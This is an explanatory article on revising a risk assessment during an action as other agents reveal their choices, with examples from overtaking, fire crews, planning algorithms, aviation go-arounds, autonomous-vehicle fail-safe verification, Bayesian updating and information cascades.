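# Revising a risk assessment during an action as other agents reveal their choices

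## What it means to revise a risk assessment during an action

A risk assessment is an agent's current estimate of how likely its action is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. The agent may be a person, a crew, a company or a computer program that acts on its own. People usually make the assessment before they start. But when other agents are around, part of the risk depends on what they will do, and often they have not yet acted or even decided. The acting agent has to start with a guess about them, which can turn out to be wrong partway through. An agent revises its risk assessment during an action when it changes the estimate in response to revealed choices and then asks whether to continue. A revealed choice is anything another agent does, prepares to do or refrains from doing that gives the acting agent evidence of what that other agent has decided.

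Fire services have long had a similar practice. In the Home Office's *Dynamic Management of Risk at Operational Incidents* (1998), a guide for British fire crews, "dynamic risk assessment" means assessing risk continuously as the incident changes, so that the crew can put controls in place in time. Under the National Fire Chiefs Council's current guidance, *Risk assessment at an incident*, commanders also make a more detailed written assessment as soon as they have time, and repeat it at intervals. Unlike a fire, other agents can watch the crew and wait to see whether it will go in, so revising a risk assessment in response to them also involves game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

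### An action in progress

An action takes place over a stretch of time. An agent that abandons it partway usually loses more the later it withdraws. The point of no return is the last moment at which withdrawing is still possible or still better than going on.

Overtaking on a two-lane road is a good example because highway engineers have worked it out in feet and seconds. *Passing Sight Distance Criteria* (2008), a study for the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program, gives the history. In the early 1970s two groups of researchers independently noticed that at some moment in the manoeuvre the driver can no longer safely give up. One group called it the point of no return, the other the critical position. A 1976 paper defined it exactly as the place where aborting the pass and completing it need the same length of clear road. The driver can drop back behind the slower car before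 then and can still brake afterwards, but braking would then need more clear road than finishing. In the current Texas design manual, TxDOT's *Passing Sight Distance*, the critical position generally comes about 40 percent of the way through the pass.

American road designers used to ignore the possibility that a driver might abandon a pass. Their rule was based on field observations from 1938 to 1941 and assumed that the driver had to finish from very early in the pass. It required 2,135 feet of clear road at 60 miles an hour. The separate rule for painting no-passing lines required only 1,000 feet, which is about right for a driver who can still abort until roughly level with the other car. The NCHRP researchers and others saw drivers abort passes on the road, and the NCHRP researchers concluded that designers could safely use the shorter distances. Texas now designs for 1,000 feet at 60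 miles an hour.

Australian road designers set separate distances for starting to overtake and for continuing. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver needs 920 metres of clear road to start but only 430 to continue. Reassessing the risk partway through therefore means judging whether it is safe to continue, which is a different question from whether it was safe to start, even when nothing unexpected has happened.

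Withdrawing from an action need not become steadily harder as the action proceeds. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies software agents built on large language models, which carry out long tasks by writing files, sending emails or making bookings. It sorts each step by what it would take to undo. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, and a newly created file can be deleted. After sending an email or booking a ticket, the agent can only make amends, with a correction or a cancellation fee. A settled payment is final. On this account, withdrawing becomes much harder at particular steps and hardly changes between them. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid the amends required for a step it has already taken and now has to take back. This result is less of a discovery than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from the paper's definitions. Still, it is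 sound practice to leave irreversible steps until late, since the agent can then withdraw easily for longer. In the paper, the agent turns back because a user changes the instructions, but the steps are just as hard to undo when the reason is another agent.

The two standard models in game theory leave out this middle stretch, when information arrives during a move. In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice and can't revise it once the choices are revealed. In a sequential game such as chess, each player sees the other's completed move before answering, so information arrives between moves.

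Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, calls the obstacle to modelling this kind of revision a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because an action must happen before anyone can observe it, so players who act at the same time seem unable to observe each other. Kuhle solves this by splitting every action into preparation and execution. Two hunters each prepare for either a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare. Each then gets a glimpse of the other's equipment, which is right more often than not but can mislead, and decides whether to go ahead or revise. If either revises, both go back to preparing and lose only time. In most of the actions relevant here, going back loses more than time, and the loss is greater the later it happens.

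### Three ways another agent's choice matters

Another agent's choice can change the outcome. Suppose the driver of the slower car speeds up while someone is overtaking. The design distances are based on the slower car keeping a steady speed, but now the pass takes longer and any oncoming traffic has more time to close in, so the danger grows whether or not the overtaking driver notices.

A choice can also reveal what the other agent knows or wants. In *Collective behavior in road crossing pedestrians*, Faria, Krause and Krause (2010) observed people waiting at the roadside for a gap in the traffic. When one person steps out, the gap stays the same, but the others learn that this person thinks it is safe. The researchers estimated that people were on average 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely to cross once a neighbour had started. Some people started and then turned back. They were more often in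 groups and tended to set off later than the rest, which the researchers took as a sign that some had relied on others and misjudged the moment. Relying on the first person can lead to this mistake because that person judged the gap a few seconds earlier.

Finally, another agent's choice may be a response to what the first agent has visibly begun. Shaon, Schneider and colleagues (2018) analysed 179 video observations at two Wisconsin crossings without signals in *Exploration of Pedestrian Assertiveness and Its Association with Driver Yielding Behavior*. Drivers gave way to 71 percent of the pedestrians who walked out without stopping, 30 percent of those who stopped but watched the traffic from the kerb or the street, and 3 percent (one driver in 29) of those who stood well back or paid no attention to the traffic. Drivers also yielded more often to people waiting in the street (56 percent)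 than to those on the kerb (37 percent).

These figures probably overstate how much stepping out influences drivers. Nobody staged the crossings, and a pedestrian who sees a car already slowing has less reason to stop, so some pedestrians may have kept going because the driver was yielding. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since Shaon and colleagues had a separate category, the "hard yield", for cases in which an assertive pedestrian forced a nearby driver to brake sharply.

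The distinction matters because the acting agent needs different information in each case. If another agent's choice changes the outcome, the acting agent needs to know how likely that choice is and how much harm it would do. If the choice reveals something, the acting agent needs to know how reliable it is as evidence. A response is the hardest to assess because its probability depends on what the acting agent has done. A pedestrian who estimated from the kerb whether a car would stop needs a new estimate once they are in the road. A single choice can matter in all three ways. A driver who brakes makes the crossing safer, shows that they have seen the pedestrian, and may be responding to the pedestrian's first step off the kerb.

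### A lorry on a single-lane bridge

In a simple example, a lorry starts a ten-minute crossing of a single-lane bridge while another driver waits on the opposite side. The probability p that this driver also enters the bridge is 0.05 at the start. If the driver does enter, the two vehicles meet near the far end, which counts as a loss of 100. A clear crossing counts as a gain of 10. The lorry can also back out after t minutes, for a loss of t.

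Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. It is what a choice would bring per attempt if the agent could face the same situation many times over. Going on brings 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, so its expected value is

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p.

When p is 0.05, the expected value of crossing is 4.5. Staying off the bridge has a value of zero, so the lorry driver is right to start, even though the lorry would meet another vehicle on one such crossing in twenty.

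The example is simplified. The units are arbitrary, and the 100 covers everything that goes wrong in a meeting, including the lost crossing. It assumes that backing out always works and that the meeting comes late, which gives the lorry driver most of ten minutes to learn something useful. There is no fixed minute at which withdrawing stops being the better choice, because that depends on p as well as t, and p can change at any time.

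Each kind of influence occurs on the bridge. If the driver opposite enters, a gain of 10 becomes a loss of 100. If that driver switches off the engine, the lorry driver learns something about the other's plans, though nothing on the bridge has changed. The driver opposite may also be waiting because the lorry is already in view. The figure of 0.05 has to reflect this, so it would be wrong for a lorry hidden by fog.

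### The terms and the order of the steps

A *premise* is a fact that the original assessment, or someone's approval of the action, relied on and that may stop being true. On the bridge, one premise is that the driver opposite can see the lorry. Under the Home Office maxim, fire crews may take great but calculated risks with their own lives to save people who can still be saved, and no risk for lives already lost. A premise of going in is therefore that someone inside can still be saved. If that stops being true, the crew should come out, even if the fire is no worse than before.

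A *trigger* is an observation or a lapse of time that prompts a re-check. Headlights moving on the far bank and two minutes without looking at the other side would both be triggers. Similarly, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar tells planners to find the "load-bearing, vulnerable" assumptions under a plan and to choose "signposts" for them.

The *re-check* is a fresh evaluation, full or partial, of whether the action in progress is still acceptable, and it may leave the plan unchanged. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, separates the question of when to reopen an intention from the question of how to revise the plan afterwards. For example, someone with tickets for a Broadway musical may hear that a favourite artist is playing nearer home, think it over and still go to the musical. Cariani stresses that the test for reopening an intention must take less effort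 than full deliberation, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate from scratch all the time. For the same reason, a trigger has to be something the agent can notice with little effort.

A *fallback* is a safe way out that the agent has verified in advance and can take if the re-check fails. For the lorry on the bridge, the fallback is to reverse off. In practice, it can do this only if no other vehicle has pulled onto the bridge behind it, so other agents can remove a fallback as well as make it necessary.

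Finally, *commitment* means a choice that can no longer be reversed, or can be reversed only at a loss, whether or not others know of it. It does not require a promise. Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* models players who may change their minds as often as they wish but incur a penalty each time, and this penalty commits them. In this sense the lorry is more committed at minute eight than at minute one. Whether that helps its driver depends partly on whether the driver opposite can tell.

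The Home Office guide has incident commanders size up the situation, choose a way of working, weigh its risks against its benefits, add controls if the balance is wrong, and weigh again before proceeding. As the incident develops they go round the same loop, and they halt the task if the risk outweighs what there is to gain. For an agent acting among others, the order is much the same:

1. Before starting, record the premises, verify a fallback and estimate the risk.
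2. Start, and watch what the other agents do, prepare or leave undone.
3. Update the probabilities from what they reveal.
4. Decide whether an observation, or the time since the last look, calls for a re-check.
5. Carry out the re-check, keeping those parts of the original assessment whose premises still hold.
6. Continue, change course or withdraw, while withdrawing is still the agent's to choose.

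If the action continues, the agent goes back to watching the other agents. They may be watching it too, and drawing their own conclusions from its latest decision.

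## Before starting: recorded assumptions, exits and a fallback

Most of the work of a good re-check happens before the action begins. Suppose the lorry driver sees headlights move on the far bank three minutes into the crossing. To decide whether to go on, the driver needs to know what the figure of 0.05 rested on, how long reversing will remain possible, and whether the bridge behind is clear. A driver who worked these out beforehand can decide in seconds, instead of redoing the whole assessment on the bridge with less time. If nobody checked that the lorry could reverse, the driver may conclude that the crossing is now too risky and still have no better option than to carry on.

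### Recording what the plan depends on

In 1972, the software of the robot Shakey recorded, for each step of a plan, the conditions under which the rest of the plan would still work, and the robot compared them with what it observed. In 2007, Fritz and McIlraith extended the idea in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, from checking whether a plan still works to checking whether it is still the best one. They were interested in applying this to robot football, where the robots observe the field about ten times a second and don't have time to replan after each observation.

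The conditions come from regression, which here means working backwards from the goal and has nothing to do with the statistical method of that name. Start with the last step and ask what must be true just before it for the goal to be true just after it. Then ask the same about the step before, and so on back to the start. Muise, McIlraith and Beck, in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, give the simplest version. For a set of facts ψ that must hold after an action a, the facts that must hold before it are

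R[ψ, a] = (ψ \ ADD(a)) ∪ PRE(a).

The condition that must hold before the action is ψ without the facts the action makes true (ADD), plus the facts it needs (PRE). If the action would make any fact in ψ false, no such condition exists and the action can't go in that place.

Fritz and McIlraith use the example of a buyer who drives to a market, buys goods and takes them to a depot. The details and numbers below are made up so the example can be worked by hand. The goal is to have the goods at the depot. The last step, driving back, achieves this if the goods are in the van, the van is at Market 1 and the road is open. Before that, buying puts the goods in the van, so the condition that they are in the van is replaced by the condition that Market 1 has them in stock. The first step, driving out, puts the van at Market 1 and requires it to be at the depot beforehand.

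| Step | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|
| 1. Drive to Market 1 | Van at the depot; road open; goods in stock at Market 1 |
| 2. Buy the goods | Van at Market 1; road open; goods in stock at Market 1 |
| 3. Drive back to the depot | Van at Market 1; road open; goods in the van |

Suppose another buyer empties the shelves at Market 1. If this happens before step 2, the plan has failed. After step 2 it makes no difference, because the stock at Market 1 is no longer on the list. The agent doesn't have to work this out during the trip, since the planner did so before the agent left.

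The agent also needs to remember the alternatives to tell whether its plan is still the best. A planner considers and rejects many other plans, and Fritz and McIlraith store each of these with a formula for its cost and the value the formula gave at the time. Say the buyer needs four crates. Market 1 costs 10 to reach, 10 to return from and 5 per crate, so the plan costs 10 + 4 × 5 + 10 = 40. Market 2 is further away but its crates are cheaper, so that plan costs 15 + 4 × 3 + 15 = 42. The drive to Market 3 alone costs 45, so the planner stopped working out that plan without checking the prices.

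When something changes, the agent recalculates only the formulas that mention the changed fact:

- If Market 3 cuts its prices, no stored formula mentions them, and the agent carries on without calculating anything.
- If the seller at Market 1 raises the price to 5.25, the plan costs 41, which is still less than 42, and the agent carries on.
- If the order grows to six crates before the van leaves, Market 1 costs 50 and Market 2 costs 48, so the agent has to replan.

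The test can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the sellers at Markets 1 and 2 both raise their prices by 2. The plan now costs 48 and the trip to Market 2 costs 50, but the stored entry for Market 3 is still 45, so the agent stops to replan. It will end up with the same plan, because the 45 covers only the drive there, not the goods or the drive back. Fritz and McIlraith prove that a plan that passes the test is still optimal, but a plan that fails may be optimal too, and the agent would have to do the planning the test was meant to avoid to find out.

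They tested this on standard problems from a planning competition, changing one fact at a time and comparing their check with replanning from scratch. In the shopping problems, the check was on average 209 times faster over 2,574 cases and slower in only eight. The change affected nothing relevant in 545 cases. The check confirmed the plan as still optimal in 1,785 cases, found that it no longer worked in 105, and flagged it as possibly no longer the best in the remaining 684. Replanning showed that the old plan was still optimal in 340 of those 684.

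The factor of 209 appears to cover the check alone. In 789 cases, or 31 percent, the agent would still have to replan afterwards. If those replans take about as long as the others, checking first is roughly three times as fast over many changes as always replanning. This still helps, particularly when an agent has to decide quickly, because in most cases it learns almost at once that it can go on.

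A plan can be easier to keep if it specifies the order of two steps only where the order matters. Muise and colleagues monitored plans of this kind, which let the agent continue as long as at least one permitted order still works. On competition problems, their method was 2 to 17 times faster than monitoring a fixed sequence and up to 2.5 times more robust to unexpected changes.

When other agents are involved, regression can miss important conditions because it finds only the facts that the planner's model already contains. The condition "goods in stock" covers what another buyer has done, but it doesn't show that the buyer is on the way, and it doesn't come with a probability. On the bridge, regression would list "the far half of the bridge is empty" as a condition for driving on, but never "the driver opposite has seen the lorry". Someone has to add by hand the premises about what others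 know and intend, and these are often the first to fail.

### Fixing the exit in advance

Airline crews decide before take-off what they will do if an engine fails. They work out a point of no return, a decision speed called V1, from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails below V1, they stop, because enough runway remains. Above V1 they continue, because the aircraft can climb on its remaining power but might not stop before the runway ends. Unlike an overtaking driver, who has to judge the critical position by eye, the crew can read their speed off an instrument.

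V1 also depends on assumptions, including that the runway ahead is clear. If another aircraft taxis onto the far end, there is less room to stop, and the real point of no return comes earlier than the calculated one. When an exit depends on other agents, the agent should record its assumptions about them alongside the exit, because the exit may not be available if they are wrong.

Deciding on an exit in advance doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Airline rules require pilots to break off a landing and climb away, which is called a go-around, if the approach is unstable below a set height, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that crews go around on only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Earlier studies by Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration, summarised by the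 Flight Safety Foundation, found that 3 to 4 percent of approaches were unstable and that crews went around on a similarly low 2 to 3 percent of those.

The other 97 percent of these decisions were not necessarily mistakes. Go-arounds have their own dangers, and crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. Pilots also told the researchers that the criteria for a stable approach were unrealistic, and Blajev and Curtis accept that the existing guidance may call for go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. Their claim that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents is also doubtful. The figure seems to come from multiplying 65 percent, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, by 83 percent, the share of runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) that a go-around could have avoided. But not every approach or landing accident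 is a runway excursion.

Even so, 83 percent of excursions is a lot. The study's clearest finding is that crews and managers had come to treat ignoring the rule as normal. It recommends revising the criteria so that pilots find them sensible, separating the definition of a stable approach from the decision to go around, and installing automatic alerts, which it describes as possibly the most effective single measure. If an exit rule often requires withdrawal when continuing is safe, people learn to ignore it, so setting the threshold needs as much care as deciding to have a rule.

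Psychologists have studied a more general tendency to continue, which they call escalation of commitment. In a classic experiment by Barry Staw, people invested a company's money, learned how the investment had turned out, and then decided how to divide a second sum. According to the summary in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), participants were most likely to put more money into the same investment when they had chosen it themselves and it had gone badly. Money already spent is not in itself a reason to spend more, so adding to the investment is a mistake unless it still looks good on its merits.

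Barkett and colleagues gave the same task to o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI language model. The model first put $10 million into one of two company divisions and later divided another $20 million between them. On average, it gave the division it had first chosen $4.65 million if that division had done badly and $14.41 million if it had done well. It gave a failing division slightly less when it had made the first choice itself than when a predecessor had, whereas people gave more when they had made the choice themselves.

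The result changed when the researchers cast the model as a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. The model then gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget on average. This effect is large but hard to call escalation in Staw's sense. An executive whose options depend on a division has a selfish reason to support it, unrelated to past spending, and the experiment had no version without these pressures for comparison.

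A third result, that two models deciding together as equals escalated in 99 percent of cases, is best set aside because the study's averages are inconsistent. Its table gives average shares of 0.462 and 0.992 for two groups of almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the table lists it as 0.487.

Later work also failed to find the human pattern in models deciding alone. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on stories about failing business projects. Some stories were textbook versions, others were newly invented, and some prompts named the effect under study. Having already invested raises the share of people who continue by about 35 percentage points, but Bose found no such effect in the model. However, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which language models recommended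 continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned past spending, even though the expected value favoured stopping.

On balance, there is little reason to assume that a language model persists with a failing course just because people do, but the evidence is thin. Both o4-mini and gpt-oss-120B are well behind current models, and the researchers asked them about projects in a story. An agent hours into its own task may behave differently, which these studies did not test. The executive experiment suggests that if the instructions give an agent a personal stake in finishing, its designers should make the exit rule independent of the agent's judgement, just as Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts for pilots.

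### Keeping a verified fallback

An exit also has to lead somewhere safe. This is hard to arrange in traffic, where the safety of stopping or swerving depends on what everyone else does next. Engineers have developed a solution called online verification, in which the vehicle checks each manoeuvre while driving instead of relying only on tests done beforehand. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried an early version on a test vehicle. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, developed the idea further so that the car always has an escape ready. Many times a minute, the car goes through the following steps:

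1. A planner proposes a trajectory, which is a path together with a speed at each moment. It aims for a comfortable ride and assumes that other road users will do what they most probably will.
2. A separate program works out every place that each of them could legally reach, moment by moment.
3. The program finds the last moment on the proposed trajectory at which the car could still avoid all of those places. Pek and Althoff call this the time-to-react, and it is the car's point of no return.
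4. From that moment, the program plans a fail-safe trajectory. It brakes if braking is enough and otherwise swerves into another lane, and it must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If the program finds one, the car may follow the proposed trajectory up to that moment, with the fail-safe trajectory attached. If it doesn't, the car stays on the last trajectory that passed the check, including its fail-safe ending.

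The safety proof is by induction. The car begins at a standstill, which is safe. In every later cycle, either the new trajectory passes the check or the car still has the old one, whose ending already allowed for everything the other road users could legally do. A failed re-check therefore never leaves the car without a safe trajectory. Once a new trajectory passes, the car can return to normal driving without completing the emergency manoeuvre.

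The room this requires depends on what the program assumes about the others. To be able to brake behind another car, the car needs a gap of at least

v² / 2a − w² / 2b + vδ,

where v and a are its own speed and hardest braking, w and b are those of the car in front, and δ is its reaction time. The first two terms give the difference between the two braking distances, and the third is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. If both cars are travelling at 13.9 metres a second (50 kilometres an hour) and can brake equally hard, then with the reaction time of 0.3 seconds that Pek and Althoff used, the gap is 4.2 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared and the one behind at only 8, it grows to 6.6 metres.

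They ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side, and the fail-safe trajectory still stopped the car in front of a foam dummy. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard. For a short time after it was too late to brake, the BMW could still escape by swerving onto the shoulder. A second fallback can therefore give an agent a later point of no return.

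Because the check doesn't depend on how the planner works, engineers can also use it with planners they don't fully trust. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to a car whose driving decisions come from a language model, and computes fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel.

The guarantee holds only if others act within what the program assumes they may do. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call this kind of guarantee "legal safety": the car never causes an accident as long as others obey traffic rules. Someone who breaks the rules can still hit it. For example, Pek and Althoff's method ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. A tailgater may therefore hit the car when it brakes as planned.

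Vehicles the car can't see are another problem. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) assume that a vehicle might be just beyond each relevant edge of the car's view, travelling at any plausible speed. They accept that this will make automated cars more cautious in the early years, but think that safety should come first and smooth traffic later.

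### Does planning for the worst make the vehicle too timid?

A car that prepares for everything others might do may hardly be able to move. Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, gives the example of overtaking a slow vehicle in the next lane. The slow vehicle might change lanes at any moment, so within a few seconds the places it could reach fill both lanes, and the car behind can't pass. A human driver sees that the slow vehicle can't block both lanes at once. Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020), in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, also note that avoiding every possible manoeuvre of other vehicles would rule out overtaking.

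Pek and Althoff's car needs proof of safety only for the next stretch and an escape from it, which is much easier to find than a whole route clear of anything other road users might do. To see how often the check would interfere, they applied it to recordings of a person driving through dense traffic near Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 percent) would have triggered the fail-safe trajectory. They judged 47 of these justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front. Of the 54 unjustified ones, 33 arose because the program lacked the right-of-way rules and predicted that other vehicles would turn across the car's path. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 percent.

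These numbers are reassuring about false alarms, but the researchers ran the check on recordings after the drives, so it never controlled the car. The recordings show how often a human's driving would fail the check in traffic where that human had already claimed gaps and negotiated turns, but not how far a car would get if it had to satisfy the check from the start.

Da proposes a different remedy, planning a set of reactions instead of a single path. The car prepares one trajectory for the case in which the slow vehicle stays in its lane and another for the case in which it moves over. Each trajectory only has to avoid collisions in its own case. The two must be identical until the car has had time to detect which case it is in, allowing for sensor delay. The car then never needs to know in advance which case will occur, because at every moment the trajectories for all the cases still possible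 agree on what to do next.

In Da's simulations, a car planning in this way overtook the slow vehicle every time, while a car that had to follow a single path avoiding everywhere other vehicles could reach never did. In a harder test, merging into a line of closely spaced cars, Da's method led to collisions in 5 percent of runs, compared with 16 percent for the other method. The test conditions somewhat favoured Da's method, because other vehicles followed scripts and, in the overtaking test, never cut in when the car was about to pass. The other method also had to find one path clear of everything for the whole planning period, which is stricter than what Pek and Althoff require. The result therefore shows that planning reactions can remove much of the excess caution, but a car with fail-safe trajectories may still be able to overtake.

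Timidity also depends on what the car does when a check fails. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024) arrange the options in layers. If the preferred manoeuvre fails the check, the vehicle tries the next best, then perhaps a simpler method or a continuation of its last command, and makes an emergency stop only if all of these fail. However, their emergency stop doesn't have to pass the check. Stopping is often safe, but not always, for instance on a level crossing, so an unverified last resort is not a fallback in the sense used here.

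Planning how the car will react can't replace a fallback either, because the car can react only to what it sees. Da concedes that if the car's sensors fail partway, safety requires a single path that avoids the others whatever they might do from then on, and that such a path may not exist.

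## Updating beliefs from what others do

The lorry driver started across the bridge with a probability of 0.05 that the driver opposite would enter. Each thing that driver does, or fails to do, should change this figure, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule is easiest to use in a hurry when the probability is written as odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.05 is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Then

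new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the other driver is about to enter, divided by its probability if that driver means to wait.

### Headlights on, headlights off

Suppose drivers who are about to enter switch on their headlights with probability 0.9, and drivers who mean to wait do so with probability 0.15, perhaps out of habit. If the headlights come on, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.15 = 6, so the odds that the driver is about to enter rise from 1:19 to 6:19, a probability of 6/25, or 0.24. Suppose also that drivers about to enter then roll forward with probability 0.5, and the others with probability 0.1. If the vehicle rolls forward, the odds rise by another factor of 5, to 30:19, and the probability is 0.61.

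If the headlights stay off, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.85, or about 0.12, and the probability falls to about 0.006. Inaction is also evidence, provided the lorry driver has watched for long enough that a driver about to enter would have switched the lights on. An agent that updates only when something happens would keep its estimate at 0.05, which is about eight times too high.

The probability that drivers who mean to wait will switch on their headlights matters as much as the probability that drivers about to enter will, though it is easier to forget. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.15, seeing the headlights on would raise the estimated risk only to 0.14.

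Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the figures for rolling forward describe drivers whose headlights are already on. Otherwise, the lorry driver may count the same evidence twice. In many vehicles, for example, the lights come on automatically with the engine. If the lorry driver hears such a vehicle start, sees its lights and multiplies the odds by 6 for each, the resulting probability is 0.65, when it should still be 0.24.

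### Several agents, one piece of evidence

Double counting is harder to spot when the evidence comes from several agents. Suppose three drivers each have a private clue about whether a bridge is safe, and consider both answers equally likely before seeing it. Each clue is right two times in three, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2. If all three judge alone and cross, the odds that the bridge is safe are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. If the second and third copied the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, and they would stay the same if fifty more drivers copied the first driver too.

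Even careful people can end up copying others. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, using an example where people choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. Ann follows her own clue. Bob makes the same choice if his clue agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out, and the model assumes that he follows his own. If Ann and Bob choose alike, Carol should join them whatever her own clue suggests, because their two clues outweigh hers. Her choice then reveals nothing about her clue, so everyone after her is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade, in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their private information.

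If each person's clue is right two times in three, the odds that a cascade is right are 4 to 1, because it rests on only two clues. It is therefore wrong one time in five, however many people join it. If Ann's clue is even slightly more reliable than the others', Bob should copy her whatever his own clue is, and everyone's choice then depends on her clue alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, avoided this by having its judges vote in inverse order of seniority.

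The model leaves out several things that help people learn. Choices in the model are all or nothing, but a driver's approach speed can reveal more about their confidence than the fact that they crossed. If some people occasionally get overwhelming evidence, one of them will eventually break a mistaken cascade. If people could see each other's clues, those late in the line would almost always choose correctly, so an agent that can ask others what they saw should do that instead of counting how many moved.

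Artificial agents may give correlated evidence even when none of them has watched another, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. These figures come from test questions, so they don't carry over directly to agents observing a shared situation, but they are a good reason not to treat the same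 step by three AI agents as three independent pieces of evidence.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

In a cascade, people act in a fixed order. If they can choose when to act, some will wait to learn from others. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, analysed firms that may or may not have an opportunity to invest. More firms have an opportunity when times are good, so having one is a good sign, and seeing another firm invest is a further good sign. Firms can't undo an investment, and waiting reduces its value.

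A version with two firms and made-up numbers can be solved by hand. Good and bad times are equally likely. A firm gets an opportunity with probability 2/3 in good times and 1/3 in bad times. Investing costs 60 and returns 100 in good times and nothing in bad times. A firm with an opportunity puts the chance of good times at 2/3, so it expects to gain 6.7 by investing now. If it knew that the other firm also had an opportunity, it would put the chance at 4/5 and expect to gain 20. Waiting one period reduces any gain by a tenth.

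If the other firm always invests as soon as it can, waiting is better. The other firm has an opportunity with probability 5/9, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 5/9 × 20 = 10. But if the other firm always waits, a firm learns nothing by waiting, which is then worth only 0.9 × 6.7 = 6. When each firm invests at once with probability 2/3, waiting and investing at once are both worth 6.7. Each firm then gains the same amount as it would if it couldn't see the other. Lecture notes on the model from Ohio State University describe this as a general property of the equilibrium, in which delay uses up all the gains from learning.

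Delay also makes inaction misleading. If both firms have an opportunity to invest, there is a one in nine chance that both wait. Each then takes the other's inaction as a bad sign and lowers its estimated probability of good times to 0.59, just too low to justify the cost. Neither ever invests, although together they had enough evidence to go ahead. Chamley and Gale found that with many firms, a period of little investment is followed by either a surge or a collapse.

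An observer who sees ten agents move within seconds of each other may learn only what one of them knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 1997 model by Zhang in which each agent privately knows how good its own information is. Agents with poor information wait longer, so everyone waits until the best-informed agent moves, and then all the others follow immediately.

The low figure of 0.006 for the bridge was based on the assumption that a driver about to enter would nearly always switch on the lights. Suppose instead that such drivers often wait to see whether the lorry will keep coming, and leave their lights off with probability 0.6. Seeing no lights on the far bank then lowers the risk only from 0.05 to 0.036.

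### Signals sent on purpose

The driver opposite may also want their headlights to be seen. Suppose drivers who mean to wait have learned that flashing their headlights makes lorries back out and leave the bridge free, and now do so with probability 0.6. Drivers about to enter still flash theirs with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.5, so seeing headlights raises the risk only to 0.07. Bluffing makes headlights much weaker evidence, even when the driver flashing them isn't bluffing.

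The figure of 0.6 isn't fixed, because how often drivers bluff depends on how lorry drivers respond. If the lorry driver backed out at every flash, every waiting driver would flash. Drivers who mean to wait would then flash slightly more often than those about to enter, so the lorry driver would have no reason to back out. If the lorry driver ignored headlights, nobody would bother to bluff, and a flash would again be strong evidence that a driver was about to enter. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2015) calls this a "circular dependence between strategies and beliefs", which makes such games hard to solve.

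Game theorists deal with the circle by looking for strategies and beliefs that fit each other. Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, defines a perfect Bayesian equilibrium for a sender who knows something private and a receiver who sees only what the sender does:

- Whatever the sender privately knows, the sender's action is the best available, given how the receiver responds.
- After every action that the sender's strategy can produce, the receiver updates by Bayes' rule, using that strategy for the likelihoods, and responds in the best way given the result.
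- After any other action, the receiver's response must be the best one for some belief, but the definition doesn't say which.

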